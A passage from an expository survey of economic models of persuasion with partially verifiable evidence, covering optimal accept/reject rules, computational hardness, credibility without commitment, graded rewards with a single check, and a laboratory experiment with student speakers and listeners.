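| 3 | reject | 1/16 | m3 | | |
| 4 | accept | 1/16 | m1, m3, m4, m5 | m4 | nobody |
| 5 | accept | 2/16 | m3, m5 | m5 | 8 |
| 6 | reject | 3/16 | m2, m3, m6 | | |
| 7 | reject | 1/16 | m1, m2, m3, m6 | | |
| 8 | reject | 3/16 | m1, m2, m3, m5 | | |

The listener should certainly accept m4, which is unavailable in every reject state. The next table compares the possible additions.

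| Statements accepted | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| m4 | 1, 2, 5 | none | 7/16 |
| m1, m4 | 2, 5 | 7, 8 | 8/16 |
| m4, m5 | 1, 2 | 8 | 8/16 |
| m1, m4, m5 | 2 | 7, 8 | 6/16 |
| m2, m4 | 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 9/16 |
| m2, m4, m5 | none | 6, 7, 8 | 7/16 |

The best rule accepts m1, m4 and m5. Compared with accepting only m4, adding m1 or m5 alone raises the error probability, but adding both lowers it. This is because either addition makes the listener wrongly accept the speaker in state 8, and adding the other causes no further mistake in that state.

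To find the best combination without trying them all, Sher turns the problem into a network. It has a source, a sink and a point for each state, connected by three sets of arrows:

- from the source to each accept state x, with capacity p(x);
- from each accept state x to every reject state that has all the statements available in x, with unlimited capacity;
- from each reject state y to the sink, with capacity p(y).

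A cut divides the points into two groups, one containing the source and the other the sink. Let the listener accept in the states on the source's side and reject in the others. The capacity of the cut is the total capacity of the arrows from the source's side to the sink's side. No unlimited arrow crosses the cut, because the listener would then have to accept a deserving speaker and reject someone who could present the same evidence, which is impossible. The arrows that do cross are those into accept states that he wrongly rejects and those out of reject states that he wrongly accepts, so the capacity equals the error probability. Finding the cut with the smallest capacity is a classical problem with fast algorithms.

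By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the capacity of the minimum cut equals the largest flow the network can carry from source to sink. In the example, the largest flow sends 2/16 through states 2 and 6, 1/16 through 1 and 7, 1/16 through 1 and 8, and 2/16 through 5 and 8. In each of these pairs, the undeserving speaker can produce everything that the deserving one can, so the pair is an L and its two error probabilities add up to at least 1. The flow through each state never exceeds that state's probability, so every rule has an error probability of at least 6/16, even if it uses random requests. The same flow gives the speaker a strategy that supports the rule when the listener cannot commit.

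### Fast and slow problems

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The best dynamic rule is tractable for any kind of evidence, because P0 is a linear programme of moderate size. The best static rule is tractable under foresight, and an algorithm can quickly check whether foresight holds. But Sher proves that finding the best static rule is NP-hard in general. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, which would mean that P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that.

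Sher's proof uses set cover, the NP-hard problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. He turns each element into an accept state and each set into a statement. Each statement is available in the accept states for its set's elements and in one reject state of its own. He chooses the probabilities so that wrongly rejecting in one accept state counts twice as much as wrongly accepting in all the reject states together. The listener must therefore accept at least one statement available in each accept state, and each statement he accepts makes him wrongly accept in one more reject state. The listener's best rule is to accept the shortest list of statements that covers all the accept states.

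Making random requests therefore simplifies the listener's computation and gives an error probability that is at least as low. But the size of the input includes the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no fact. Twenty such facts give about a million states, and if half of them are accept states, the second constraint in P0 consists of about 275 billion inequalities. Symmetry can make the problem much smaller. When the listener wants an even number of ones, Sher needs only three unknowns, however many bits there are: one error for all accept states, one for all reject states and one probability for all requests.

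*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) extends the hardness result to a related problem, in which each type of agent can report only certain types and a principal then chooses an outcome. The usual shortcut is to consider only mechanisms where everyone reports truthfully. This is guaranteed to be safe only if the possible lies are transitive, meaning that if type 1 can pass as type 2, and type 2 as type 3, then type 1 can pass as type 3. Without the shortcut, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even if there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences. The problem remains hard when the principal can use lotteries over outcomes.

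### Settling for a nearly optimal static rule

If the best static rule is too hard to find, the listener might accept one that is nearly as good. Hoefer and colleagues measure a rule by its probability of leading to the right decision, which is 1 minus the error probability. An algorithm has an approximation ratio of r if the rule it finds is at least 1/r times as likely as the best rule to lead to the right decision.

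The listener can guarantee a ratio of 2 with almost no computation by choosing the better of accepting everyone and rejecting everyone, which is right at least half the time. Hoefer and colleagues prove that, for any ε above 0, guaranteeing a ratio of 2 − ε is NP-hard. In the worst cases, a rule that is almost always right may exist, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one that is right much more than half the time. They also find better guarantees when the evidence has more structure.

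| Kind of problem | Ratio that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any evidence | 2 |
| At most d statements in each state | 2 − 1/d² |
| At most two statements in each state | 1.1 |
| Foresight | 1 |
| Only one accept state, or only one reject state | 1 |
| The sets of states where any two statements are available are nested or do not overlap | 1 |

The 1.1 guarantee covers every problem where the speaker can show one of two aspects, including the job example. The algorithm represents each statement by a vector, solves an easier problem with these vectors, and uses random numbers to convert the solution into a yes or no for each statement. Hoefer and colleagues proved the ratio with computer assistance. For larger d, their algorithm solves a linear programme that gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, and accepts the statement with that probability. It compares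 the resulting rule with accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. The randomness is only in the search, so the listener gets a deterministic rule.

These guarantees limit the probability of error only weakly. If the best rule is right 99 percent of the time, a ratio of 1.1 guarantees only 90 percent, so the error probability could be ten times the minimum. For d = 3, the ratio is 17/9, which guarantees a rule that is right only about 53 percent of the time, even if a perfect rule exists. An algorithm may do much better than these worst cases on a particular problem. For a problem of moderate size, the listener can also give the integer programme to a standard solver, which may find the best rule in reasonable time, though there is no general guarantee that it will.

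The speaker may also face a hard computation. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) considers a sender who reports some of the facts to raise a receiver's belief in a particular claim. Deciding whether any selection of facts can raise that belief to a given level is NP-complete, though the receiver in that model has not announced a rule. If the rule is a short list of persuasive statements, the speaker only has to check whether she has one of them. But if she can combine many facts and the rule is complicated, she may miss a combination that would have persuaded the listener. Both deserving and undeserving speakers would then fail more often than the error probability calculation assumes.

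## Keeping to the rule without commitment

An employer who has announced that only the first firm's reference counts has no reason to make an exception for a good letter from the second, because a worker who knew the rule and had two good records would have brought the first firm's letter. The employer also wants to hire anyone who brings a good letter from the first firm, since she probably deserves the job. He never wants to break the rule, so he loses nothing if he cannot commit to it.

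To see whether the same is true of other rules, Glazer and Rubinstein turned their 2006 model into a game in which the listener answers the speaker's statement as he likes. They call a rule credible if he follows it in some sequential equilibrium of this game. In such an equilibrium, the speaker's statements are a best reply to the rule, and the rule is a best reply to the beliefs the listener forms from them. If he hears a statement that she was not expected to make in any state, he may attribute it to any state where it is available.

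### A guest for a news programme

In one of the 2006 examples, the listener wants a television guest with strong views, whatever those views are. Each candidate is one of four types.

| Type | Right answer | Probability | What the candidate can do in an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | invite | 0.2 | talk like a hawk, or stay silent |
| Dove | invite | 0.2 | talk like a dove, or stay silent |
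| Pretender | reject | 0.3 | talk like either, or stay silent |
| Ignorant | reject | 0.3 | stay silent |

A listener who takes statements at face value considers only who could have made them. Dovish talk could come from a dove or a pretender, so he puts the chance of a real dove at 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent, and rejects the candidate. He treats hawkish talk the same way, so he invites nobody and errs with probability 0.4. He mistakenly counts every pretender twice, once as a possible dove and once as a possible hawk, although each pretender can make only one statement.

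If he instead invites anyone who talks like a hawk or a dove, he errs only with pretenders, and the error probability falls to 0.3. No rule does better, because to reject pretenders more often he would also have to reject both hawks and doves more often, and together they are more common than pretenders.

Suppose he has announced this rule and hears a candidate talk like a dove. If pretenders always pose as doves, the chance that she is a real dove is again 40 percent, and he would rather break his word. If they pose as doves half the time, the chance is 0.2/0.35, or 4/7, and he is willing to keep his word. The same is then true when a candidate talks like a hawk. Glazer and Rubinstein call the equal split a knife-edge condition, but he will keep to the rule whenever pretenders pose as doves between one third and two thirds of the time. A pretender is invited whichever type she poses as,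 so she is willing to mix in these proportions, though she has no reason to prefer them.

### The credibility theorems

In 2004, Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, with two aspects and one check, an optimal rule built from the linear programme, with errors of 0, 1/2 or 1, is credible even if the listener can choose which aspect to check after he hears the claim. In 2006, they proved a similar result for static rules, showing that every optimal one in a finite problem is credible. Sher extended the credibility result to dynamic rules for any kind of evidence. In his game, the listener can request any item, reject without a request, or ignore the evidence he receives, and the game still has an equilibrium with the same errors as the best rule.

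People who announce rules in advance often want to break them later. A teacher may announce an exam to make her students study, but once they have studied she would rather not mark it. Glazer and Rubinstein knew of no general principle explaining why the listener's problem is different. One reason is that, under a rule without lotteries, all persuasive statements are equally good for the speaker, who can therefore choose among them in whatever proportions keep the listener willing to say yes.

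The 2006 proof shows that suitable proportions always exist. It replaces statements with bridges over a river, and the speakers in each state with a group of travellers who can use only some of the bridges. People on the far bank welcome travellers from the accept states but not those from the reject states. An official who cannot tell them apart opens the bridges that maximize the number of welcome travellers who cross minus the number of unwelcome ones. His policy is credible if the travellers can spread themselves so that unwelcome travellers are not in the majority on any open bridge and welcome ones are not in the majority at any closed bridge.

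Suppose the policy is optimal but most travellers on an open bridge are unwelcome. Some of the unwelcome may be able to move to another open bridge where the welcome are in the majority, or to a balanced bridge if other unwelcome travellers there can move on in turn. They don't mind moving, since they get across either way. If the unwelcome are still in the majority on some bridge once no useful moves remain, they can cross only by a group of bridges that carries more unwelcome travellers than welcome ones. The official could do better by closing the whole group, so the policy was not optimal. A similar argument shows that he should open some bridges if the welcome remain in the majority at a closed one.

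### A mixture of lies from the dual programme

When the listener checks at random, the speaker's lies must also keep the listener willing to randomize. Glazer and Rubinstein find suitable lies using the dual of the linear programme. The dual is a second programme that has one unknown for each constraint of the first and the same optimal value. For two aspects, the main constraints come from the L's, so the dual gives each L a nonnegative weight λ. It maximizes the sum of these weights, provided that the L's containing each state x have a total weight of at most p(x). Counting L's that do not overlap is a special case in which each chosen L has weight 1/N.

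The weights tell the speaker what to claim:

- In an accept state, she tells the truth.
- In a reject state x, she takes each L that contains x and claims its accept state with probability λ/p(x). She tells the truth with any probability left over.

In the example where the judge wants two four-valued testimonies to differ, there are 12 L's, one for each accept state, and an optimal solution gives each a weight of 1/96. The state where both witnesses said 3 has probability 1/16 and belongs to six of the L's, so the lawyer makes each of six false claims with probability 1/6. These are the six claims that change only one value, so this is the lying strategy we considered earlier.

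After the claim (3, 4), the judge knows that it is true with probability 6/8, that both witnesses said 3 with probability 1/8, and that both said 4 with probability 1/8. The two possible lies are equally likely, and questioning each witness would expose a different one, so the judge is willing to choose between them by tossing a coin. If the lawyer lied only about the second witness, the judge would question only that witness.

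The general proof uses complementary slackness, a property of optimal solutions. An L has a positive weight only if its three errors add up to exactly 1, so every lie the speaker tells with some chance of success is one of her best. If the error in a reject state is positive, the weights of the L's containing it add up to its full probability, so a speaker who could succeed there never confesses. Each L also adds the same weight to both of its reject states, so after any claim the listener is as likely to face a liar who would pass a check of the first aspect as one who would pass a check of the second.

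Sher's dual has a variable for each pair of an accept state and a reject state, which determines how often a speaker in the reject state claims the accept state. Under foresight, these variables are the flows in his network. In his eight-state example, a speaker in state 8 can succeed under the best rule by claiming state 1 or state 5. The largest flow sends 1/16 through states 1 and 8 and 2/16 through states 5 and 8, so she claims state 1 a third of the time and state 5 otherwise. A claim of state 1 is then true with probability 3/5, and a claim of state 5 with probability 1/2, so the listener is willing to accept either. If she always made the same claim, it would more likely be false than true, and he would reject it.

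### More than two answers

The result can fail if the listener has more than two possible answers. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with two states and three actions, which we can describe as an insurance claim. The claimant's loss is large with probability 0.4 and small with probability 0.6. If it is small, she has a receipt that proves this, and she can show or hide the receipt. If it is large, she has no receipt. She always prefers a large payment to a small one, and a small one to nothing. The insurer's payoffs depend on the loss.

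| Payment | Insurer's payoff if the loss is large | Insurer's payoff if the loss is small |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | −1 |
| Small | −1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The insurer's best rule without lotteries is to pay a small amount to anyone who shows a receipt and nothing to anyone else. Claimants with small losses then show their receipts, and the insurer's expected payoff is 0.6. But when a claimant arrives without a receipt, he knows her loss is large and wants to pay her a large amount. If claimants expect this, those with small losses will hide their receipts.

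In equilibrium, enough of them must do this that he is no longer eager to make large payments to people without receipts. His expected payoff is 0.2, the same as if he made a small payment to everyone. Commitment would therefore raise his expected payoff by 0.4.

A lottery can also help the insurer. Suppose a small payment is worth half as much to the claimant as a large one. The insurer could commit to tossing a coin to choose between a large payment and nothing whenever he sees no receipt. A claimant with a small loss would gain nothing by hiding her receipt, and the insurer's expected payoff would rise to 0.8.

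In 2011, Sher showed that the listener gains nothing from commitment or lotteries when the listener's utility is a concave transformation of the speaker's. This means that in each state, if the listener's payoff from each action is plotted against the speaker's, the points lie on a curve that never becomes steeper as the speaker's payoff rises. Any two points lie on such a curve. In the insurance example, the condition fails when the loss is large, because the insurer's payoff falls from 0 to −1 as the payment goes from nothing to small, then rises to 1 as the payment becomes large.

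Suppose instead that a small payment for a large loss gives the insurer 1/2 rather than −1, and that the claimant still values a small payment half as much as a large one. The condition now holds. The insurer's best rule is to make a small payment to everyone, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.8, and no lottery does better. He will also keep to this rule without commitment if at least one in six claimants with small losses hides her receipt, because a large payment to someone without a receipt is then no better for him than a small one. These claimants don't mind hiding their receipts, since they receive the same payment either way.

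### Which equilibrium?

The credibility theorems show that some equilibrium matches the best rule, but there may be others. The job example has at least three.

| Reference shown by a worker with two good records | The employer hires on a good reference from | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| First firm | the first firm | 0.1 |
| Second firm | the second firm | 0.2 |
| First firm two times in five, otherwise second | either firm | 0.3 |

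In the second equilibrium, only workers with a bad record at the second firm would bring a good letter from the first, so the employer is right to ignore it. He would prefer the first equilibrium, but he cannot reach it by changing only his own behaviour. Announcing a rule may help, because if workers believe that only the first firm's letter counts, those with two good records will bring it, and he will then want to follow the rule he announced.

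The television example also has a worse equilibrium, in which every candidate stays silent and the listener invites nobody. He can justify rejecting anyone who does speak by assuming that she is a pretender. The error probability is then back to 0.4. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge in their 2004 paper that sequential equilibrium is a rather weak requirement, because it does not restrict what the listener believes after an unexpected message. They also do not think a rule must be credible to be plausible.

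Hoefer and colleagues calculated how much a bad equilibrium can reduce the listener's chance of being right. In any equilibrium, he gives the answer that is more likely to be right after each statement, so he is right at least half the time. The best rule can at most make him right every time, so his chance of being right in the worst equilibrium is at least half his chance under the best rule.

This bound is tight. Suppose half of all applicants have a licence and should be accepted, and the others have none and should be rejected. A licence holder can show her licence or stay silent, and the others can only stay silent. A listener who accepts only applicants who show a licence never errs. But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone stays silent and he accepts them all, since a silent applicant is equally likely to have a licence or not. His error probability is then 1/2 instead of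 0.

Hoefer and colleagues also found an algorithm that computes an equilibrium in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, it cannot always find the equilibrium that is best for the listener, because that equilibrium gives him the same error probability as the best static rule, which is NP-hard to find.

### A preference for telling the truth

The silent equilibrium in the licence example is fragile. If even a few licence holders showed their licences, a silent applicant would probably not have one. The listener would then reject silent applicants, and the other licence holders would have to show their licences too.

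Hart, Kremer and Perry use this idea in *Evidence Games*. They assume that a speaker who is indifferent reveals the whole truth, and that the listener believes her if she does so unexpectedly. They show that all equilibria of this kind have the same outcome, and that it matches the listener's best rule with commitment. The result relies on three further assumptions:

- The listener chooses a reward, and the speaker wants it to be as high as possible in every state.
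- Whatever the listener believes, his expected payoff has a single peak as the reward rises.
- The speaker can always reveal everything she has, and the possible lies are transitive.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, study a listener who faces several speakers and must, for example, choose which of them receives a prize. They too find that the listener gains nothing from commitment or randomization. They assume that the speakers' types are independent, that each speaker can present evidence that proves as much as all her evidence together, and that the listener's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each speaker. A speaker's preferences may depend on her type, but only in a limited way.

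Neither paper's assumption about evidence generally holds when the speaker can show only one of several facts. A worker with two good records cannot prove both with a single letter, so a preference for telling the whole truth does not determine which letter she brings. All three equilibria in the job example remain possible.

### When the speaker understates her case

In the example with two scores, the listener will keep to his pass mark of 2/3 if every speaker shows her better score. But in the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, she may hold back her strongest fact. Antic and Chakraborty announced this result in their 2022 draft but had not yet written the section analysing play without commitment.

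We can construct such an equilibrium for the two scores. Suppose that undeserving speakers show their better score and deserving speakers show their worse one. A speaker who shows 0.6 in the first task is then either undeserving, with a second score below 0.4, or deserving, with a second score above 0.6. Both intervals have length 0.4, so the listener is indifferent between accepting and rejecting her. The same is true of every other score, so he can accept everyone. No speaker then has a reason to show a different score. Accepting everyone gives an error probability of 1/2, three times that of the best rule.

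The listener might avoid this outcome by deciding in advance which facts he will consider, even if he cannot commit to how he will respond to them. If he allows only the first score, the speaker has nothing to select. He then accepts a score of at least 1/2 and errs with probability 1/4. If he lets her choose, he may err with probability as low as 1/6 or as high as 1/2. In the 2024 version of their paper, Antic and Chakraborty identify conditions under which such a listener would, and would not, want to take away the speaker's choice of facts.

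## Checking one dimension when the reward is graded

An employer may decide how much to pay a worker rather than whether to hire her. If her pay rises with what he believes about her skills, he can sometimes learn all of them by checking only one. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, worked out exactly when this is possible.

In the model, the speaker knows n nonnegative values, a₁ to aₙ. She makes a claim about all of them, and the listener checks one dimension and learns its true value. He then forms a belief about the whole state, and her reward depends on that belief. If he is certain that the state is a, she receives V(a). Increasing any of the values never lowers V, and V is zero when every value is zero.

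The listener commits to a rule for choosing which dimension to check after each claim, but he does not control the reward. For example, he may be an interviewer who has to report what he learned to the manager who sets the pay. He achieves full learning if, in every state and whichever dimension he checks, he ends up certain of the true state. A rule that achieves this works whatever the probabilities of the states, whereas the best rule for an accept-or-reject listener usually depends on them.

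### Why the check must depend on the claim

Suppose the reward is the sum of two values. If the listener always checks the first, the speaker can claim anything about the second. The listener does better if he lets her choose which value he checks. With the two uniform scores from the earlier example, she would choose her better one. But if that score is 0.6, he estimates a total of 0.9 whether the other score is 0.1 or 0.5.

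The listener could also ask for both values and toss a coin to decide which to check. Suppose that if he finds a lie, he believes the value he has seen and treats the other as zero. A speaker with true values (2, 6) gets 8 if she is honest. If she claims (10, 6), she gets 16 when he checks the second value and 2 when he checks the first, so she expects 9, and exaggerating the first value further would raise that expectation.

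The listener can prevent this by checking each dimension with probability proportional to its claimed value. After the claim (10, 6), he checks the first value with probability 10/16. The speaker then expects (10/16) × 2 + (6/16) × 16 = 7.25, which is less than she would get by being honest.

| Claim when the true values are (2, 6) | Chance that he checks the first value | Expected reward, proportional check | Expected reward, coin toss |
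|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 25% | 8 | 8 |
| (10, 6) | 62.5% | 7.25 | 9 |
| (100, 6) | 94% | 7.89 | 54 |
| (2, 20) | 9% | 7.45 | 14 |
| (10, 10) | 50% | 4 | 4 |

The same holds for any number of dimensions. Let the true values be a₁ to aₙ and the claimed values â₁ to âₙ, with a positive claimed total of ŝ. The listener checks dimension i with probability âᵢ/ŝ.

- If the claim about dimension i is true, a check there earns the speaker ŝ. This adds (aᵢ/ŝ) × ŝ = aᵢ to her expected reward.
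- If the claim about dimension i is false, a check there earns her only aᵢ. This adds (âᵢ/ŝ) × aᵢ, which is at most aᵢ.

Each dimension therefore adds at most its true value, so no claim earns her more than a₁ + … + aₙ, which she gets by reporting honestly. If she claims that every value is zero, the listener can check any dimension, and she gets at most the one value he finds.

When the reward is a sum, the listener can achieve full learning only by checking each dimension i with probability aᵢ/s, where aᵢ is the claimed value in that dimension and s is the claimed total. Consider a speaker for whom the claim is true except that her value in dimension i is zero. Her honest reward is s − aᵢ. If she makes the claim anyway, she gets s unless the listener checks dimension i, so she expects at least (1 − pᵢ)s, where pᵢ is the probability of that check. To deter her, pᵢ must be at least aᵢ/s.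 The same is true for every dimension, and these minimums add up to 1. Since the listener can check only one dimension, each probability must equal its minimum.

### What the listener believes about a liar

Carroll and Egorov mostly use a harsher belief. When the listener finds a lie, he believes that every value is zero, including the one he has seen. The speaker who claims (10, 6) instead of (2, 6) then expects only (6/16) × 16 = 6. Believing a 0 after seeing a 2 is odd, but Carroll and Egorov suggest several interpretations. The listener may have a very slight doubt about the accuracy of the check, or the check may tell him only whether the claimed value is correct. Or the employer may refuse to hire anyone he catches lying.

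They also describe a rule that doesn't require the listener to hold any belief about liars. The speaker reports only the ratio of her values, which sets the checking probabilities, and the listener uses the value he finds to work out the others. If a speaker whose values are 2 and 6 reports a ratio of 10 to 6, the listener checks the first value with probability 10/16 and the second with probability 6/16. If he checks the first and finds 2, he takes it to be 10/16 of the total and concludes that the total is 3.2. If he checks the second and finds 6, he takes it to be 6/16 of the total and concludes that the total is 16. The speaker expects (10/16) × 3.2 + (6/16) × 16 = 8, which is what she would get by reporting the true ratio.

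Under the ratio rule, a speaker with two positive values expects the same reward from every ratio that gives both dimensions some chance of a check. She therefore gains nothing by lying, but has no strict incentive to be honest. If she must state both values and the listener assumes the unchecked one is zero after catching a lie, the same lie lowers her reward by 0.75.

On the other hand, honest mistakes do less harm under the ratio rule than under a rule that requires exact values. Suppose the speaker thinks her first value is 2.1 when it is 2. If she has to state exact values, the listener will treat her as a liar whenever he checks that dimension. Under the ratio rule, he will conclude that the total is about 7.7 or 8.1, depending on which dimension he checks. The ratio rule also works if the speaker knows only how her values compare with each other.

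### The exact condition

For other rewards, the listener again has to deter speakers who would claim state a but have only some of its values. Let S be a set of dimensions, and let a_S be the state that has the same values as a in S and zeros everywhere else. A speaker in a_S who claims a escapes detection if the check falls in S. Under the harsher belief, she gets V(a) if she escapes and nothing otherwise. The listener therefore needs

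V(a) × Σ pᵢ(a), summed over i in S, ≤ V(a_S).

He only has to worry about these lies. Any other speaker whose values match the claim exactly in S has the same chance of escaping detection, and she gains at least as much from honesty because her values outside S are no lower than zero.

The problem is like splitting a bill of V(a) among n people. If each person pays V(a)pᵢ(a), no group may pay more in total than the amount V(a_S) that it would owe by itself. Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is possible if and only if, for every state a,

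V(a) ≤ Σ λ_S V(a_S), summed over all sets S,

for every choice of nonnegative weights λ_S such that, for each dimension, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. To see that the condition is necessary, multiply the previous inequality by λ_S and add over all the sets. Each probability then counts exactly once, so the left side adds up to V(a). The converse follows from linear programming duality: if no suitable probabilities exist, there are weights that violate the condition.

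With two dimensions, the condition reduces to

V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂).

Two values together must earn no more than the sum of what each would earn alone. Suppose the reward is the square root of the total. A speaker with values (9, 16) gets 5, and the two values alone would earn 3 and 4, which sum to 7, so the condition holds. When a speaker claims these values, the listener can check the first with any probability from 20 to 60 percent. The proportional rule, which gives 36 percent, is one of many that work.

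More generally, full learning is possible whenever V is submodular, which means that the gain in reward from raising one value never grows as the other values rise. The listener can start with every value at zero, put in the claimed values one at a time, and check each dimension with probability proportional to the amount it adds to the reward. For (9, 16), the first value raises the reward from 0 to 3 and the second raises it from 3 to 5, so the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent. If the reward is the larger of the two values, he can always check the dimension with the higher claimed value.

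### Rewards that prevent full learning

Full learning fails if the reward is the smaller of two values. A speaker with (1, 1) gets 1, but speakers with (1, 0) and (0, 1) get nothing if they are honest. Either of them will claim (1, 1) if she has any chance of success. To deter both, the listener would have to check both dimensions with certainty. Full learning fails for the same reason if the reward is the product of the two values. The skills are complements in both cases, so appearing to have the second one is worth most to a speaker who already has the first.

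With three or more dimensions, a reward can be impossible to enforce with one check even if it is less than the sum of what each value would earn alone. Suppose that an employer pays 1 to a worker with one or two good records and 2 to a worker with three. The three records would earn 3 separately, which is more than 2. But a worker with two good records who claims three gets 2 unless the employer checks the bad one. To deter her, he has to check that record at least half the time. The same is true of each record, but he can check only one, so the three probabilities cannot all be at least 1/2. In the general condition, putting a weight of 1/2 on each pair of records gives the false inequality 2 ≤ 1.5.

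Carroll and Egorov leave open how much the listener can learn when he cannot learn everything. They report only the partial result, from their 2018 working paper, that he can still tell apart the states in an arbitrarily large set if V is close to submodular.

Full learning may also fail if the listener has to believe what he sees. Suppose that each of two skills can be absent, fair or good. The employer pays 2 if both are good, nothing if both are absent, and 1 otherwise. If he can pay nothing to anyone he catches lying, he can respond to a claim that both skills are good by tossing a coin to decide which one to check. A worker with one good skill and one fair skill then expects 1 from making this claim, the same as from telling the truth. But if he has to pay for a fair skill when he finds one, she gets 1 when he catches her and 2 when he doesn't. To deter her, he would have to check the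 fair skill with certainty, whichever of the two it was, and he can't do this because he can check only one skill.

This problem does not arise when V is submodular. Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is then possible even if the listener always trusts the check, although he may need different probabilities. They have an exact condition for this case only when there are two dimensions.

### Why a yes-or-no listener still errs

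A yes-or-no decision gives the speaker a reward of 1 or 0. In the job example, V(good, good) is 1 and every other pair of records earns 0, so the two-dimension condition fails. A worker with only one good record loses nothing by lying, so even a small chance of success will tempt her. By contrast, the speaker with (2, 6) gets 8 if she is honest and risks losing most of it if she exaggerates.

A yes-or-no listener has to make mistakes only when the problem contains an L, so the number of possible rewards is not what matters. For example, if the employer wanted to hire anyone with at least one good record, he could ask which record was good, check it and never make a mistake.

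If the speaker cares only about V(a), the listener gains nothing by trying to learn V(a) instead of the whole state. Carroll and Egorov show that whenever some rule reveals V(a), another reveals a itself, provided that uncertainty among states with the same reward does not change the reward. So if some rule always revealed whether the listener should say yes, full learning would also be possible.

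The yes-or-no listener can create a graded reward by committing to a lottery over acceptance, but he then has to make mistakes. Suppose again that the two scores are uniform and he wants to accept if they add up to at least 1. He accepts with a probability equal to the average of the two scores he believes the speaker has, and checks each score with a probability proportional to her claim about it. Honesty is then a best reply for every speaker, and he learns both scores. But he has to accept a speaker with (0.4, 0.4) 40 percent of the time, although he knows her scores add up to only 0.8. His error probability is 1/3, twice that of the pass mark of 2/3.

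### Other rewards, noisy checks and extra checks

A rule that achieves full learning for one reward also works if the speaker is risk averse, because an honest speaker is certain of what she will get, while a liar faces a gamble. Carroll and Egorov show that the rule therefore still works after any increasing concave transformation of the reward, such as taking the square root of the total. Sher's condition is different because it relates the listener's payoff to the speaker's.

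The reward may also depend on the speaker's true values. For example, a worker who exaggerates her skills may have to work harder afterwards to match her claims. Suppose that each unit of exaggeration requires κ more units of effort, each unit of understatement saves κ units, and anyone the employer catches lying gets nothing. Full learning is still possible if κ is between 0 and 1. If κ is above 1, a skilled worker would rather understate her skills and work less.

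Noisy checks are a more serious problem for rules based on exact claims, because almost every honest speaker would look like a liar. The ratio rule works better, but it can magnify the noise. If the speaker truthfully reports a ratio of 2 to 6 and the check shows 3 instead of 2, a listener who takes the result at face value will conclude that the total is 12 instead of 8. In their 2018 working paper, Carroll and Egorov constructed an example in which indirect rules of this kind reveal the state almost perfectly when the noise is small.

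Extra checks can make full learning possible when one check is not enough. In the job records example, suppose the employer responds to a claim of three good records by calling two of the three firms at random. A worker with two good records who makes this claim escapes detection one time in three, so her expected reward from lying is 2/3, less than the 1 she gets by being honest. A worker with one good record never escapes. If the reward is the smallest of n values, however, the listener has to check all n, because otherwise a speaker with a single zero would have some chance of lying successfully.

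### A listener who has not committed

The proportional rule does not require commitment. If the listener expects the speaker to be honest, he expects to reach the same belief whichever dimension he checks, so he is willing to use the prescribed probabilities. But if checking takes even a little effort and he can skip it, he has no reason to check a claim he already believes. The ratio rule avoids this problem because the ratio alone does not tell him the total.

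In a 2026 version of their paper, Ball and Gao let a buyer without commitment check several of the attributes that the seller names as the best. He buys at a fixed price if enough of the attributes he checks are good. This behaviour is an equilibrium only if the price is in a certain range. If the price is too low, he buys even when every attribute he checks is bad. If it is too high, he prefers to check attributes that the seller did not name, since a good result there is stronger evidence of a good product.

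In one of their examples, a product has four attributes, each worth 1 to the buyer if it is good, and the number of good attributes is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the seller names the best three and the buyer can check one, their formulas give a price range from 2/3 to 2⅓. With two checks, the range widens to between 1/4 and 2¾. The result still holds if the buyer can see the outcome of the first check before choosing the second.

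## Experiments with human speakers and listeners

A rule's error probability is calculated by assuming that the speaker finds her best reply and that the listener allows for how she chose her evidence. To test whether people behave this way, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*) had 540 students in Nottingham play a one-check game for money. The speaker saw two cards, each equally likely to show any number from 1 to 9, and made a claim about both. The listener then saw at most one card and accepted or rejected the hand. A hand was good, meaning that he should accept it, if the cards added up to at least 11 in half of the sessions and at least 9 in the other half.

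The game had three versions. In one the listener saw no card, in another he chose which card to see, and in the third the speaker chose. Each student played one version for 30 rounds, always as speaker or always as listener, with a randomly chosen partner each round. After every round both players saw the true cards. The speaker earned 50 pence for each acceptance and the listener earned 50 pence for each right decision.

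The listener could not commit to a rule. In theory this need not hurt him, because some equilibrium matches the best rule with commitment, whoever chooses the card. In that equilibrium, he accepts exactly those speakers who have a card of at least 7, or at least 6 when the hand needs only 9. But there are also worse equilibria, including one where the speaker chooses the card and the evidence is no use to the listener. The experiment therefore tests whether people find a good equilibrium when nobody announces a rule.

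| Total needed | Who chooses the card | Right decisions, best equilibrium | Right decisions, observed | Acceptances, best equilibrium | Acceptances, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | no card shown | 56% | 52% | 0% | 44% |
| 11 | listener | 81% | 78% | 56% | 54% |
| 11 | speaker | 81% | 77% | 56% | 52% |
| 9 | no card shown | 66% | 64% | 100% | 71% |
| 9 | listener | 89% | 87% | 69% | 70% |
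| 9 | speaker | 89% | 83% | 69% | 68% |

Seeing one card helped the listeners a great deal, and they came close to the best equilibrium. They did slightly better when they chose the card themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each version had only eight independent groups of players at each threshold, so the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage.

### How the players chose and judged the cards

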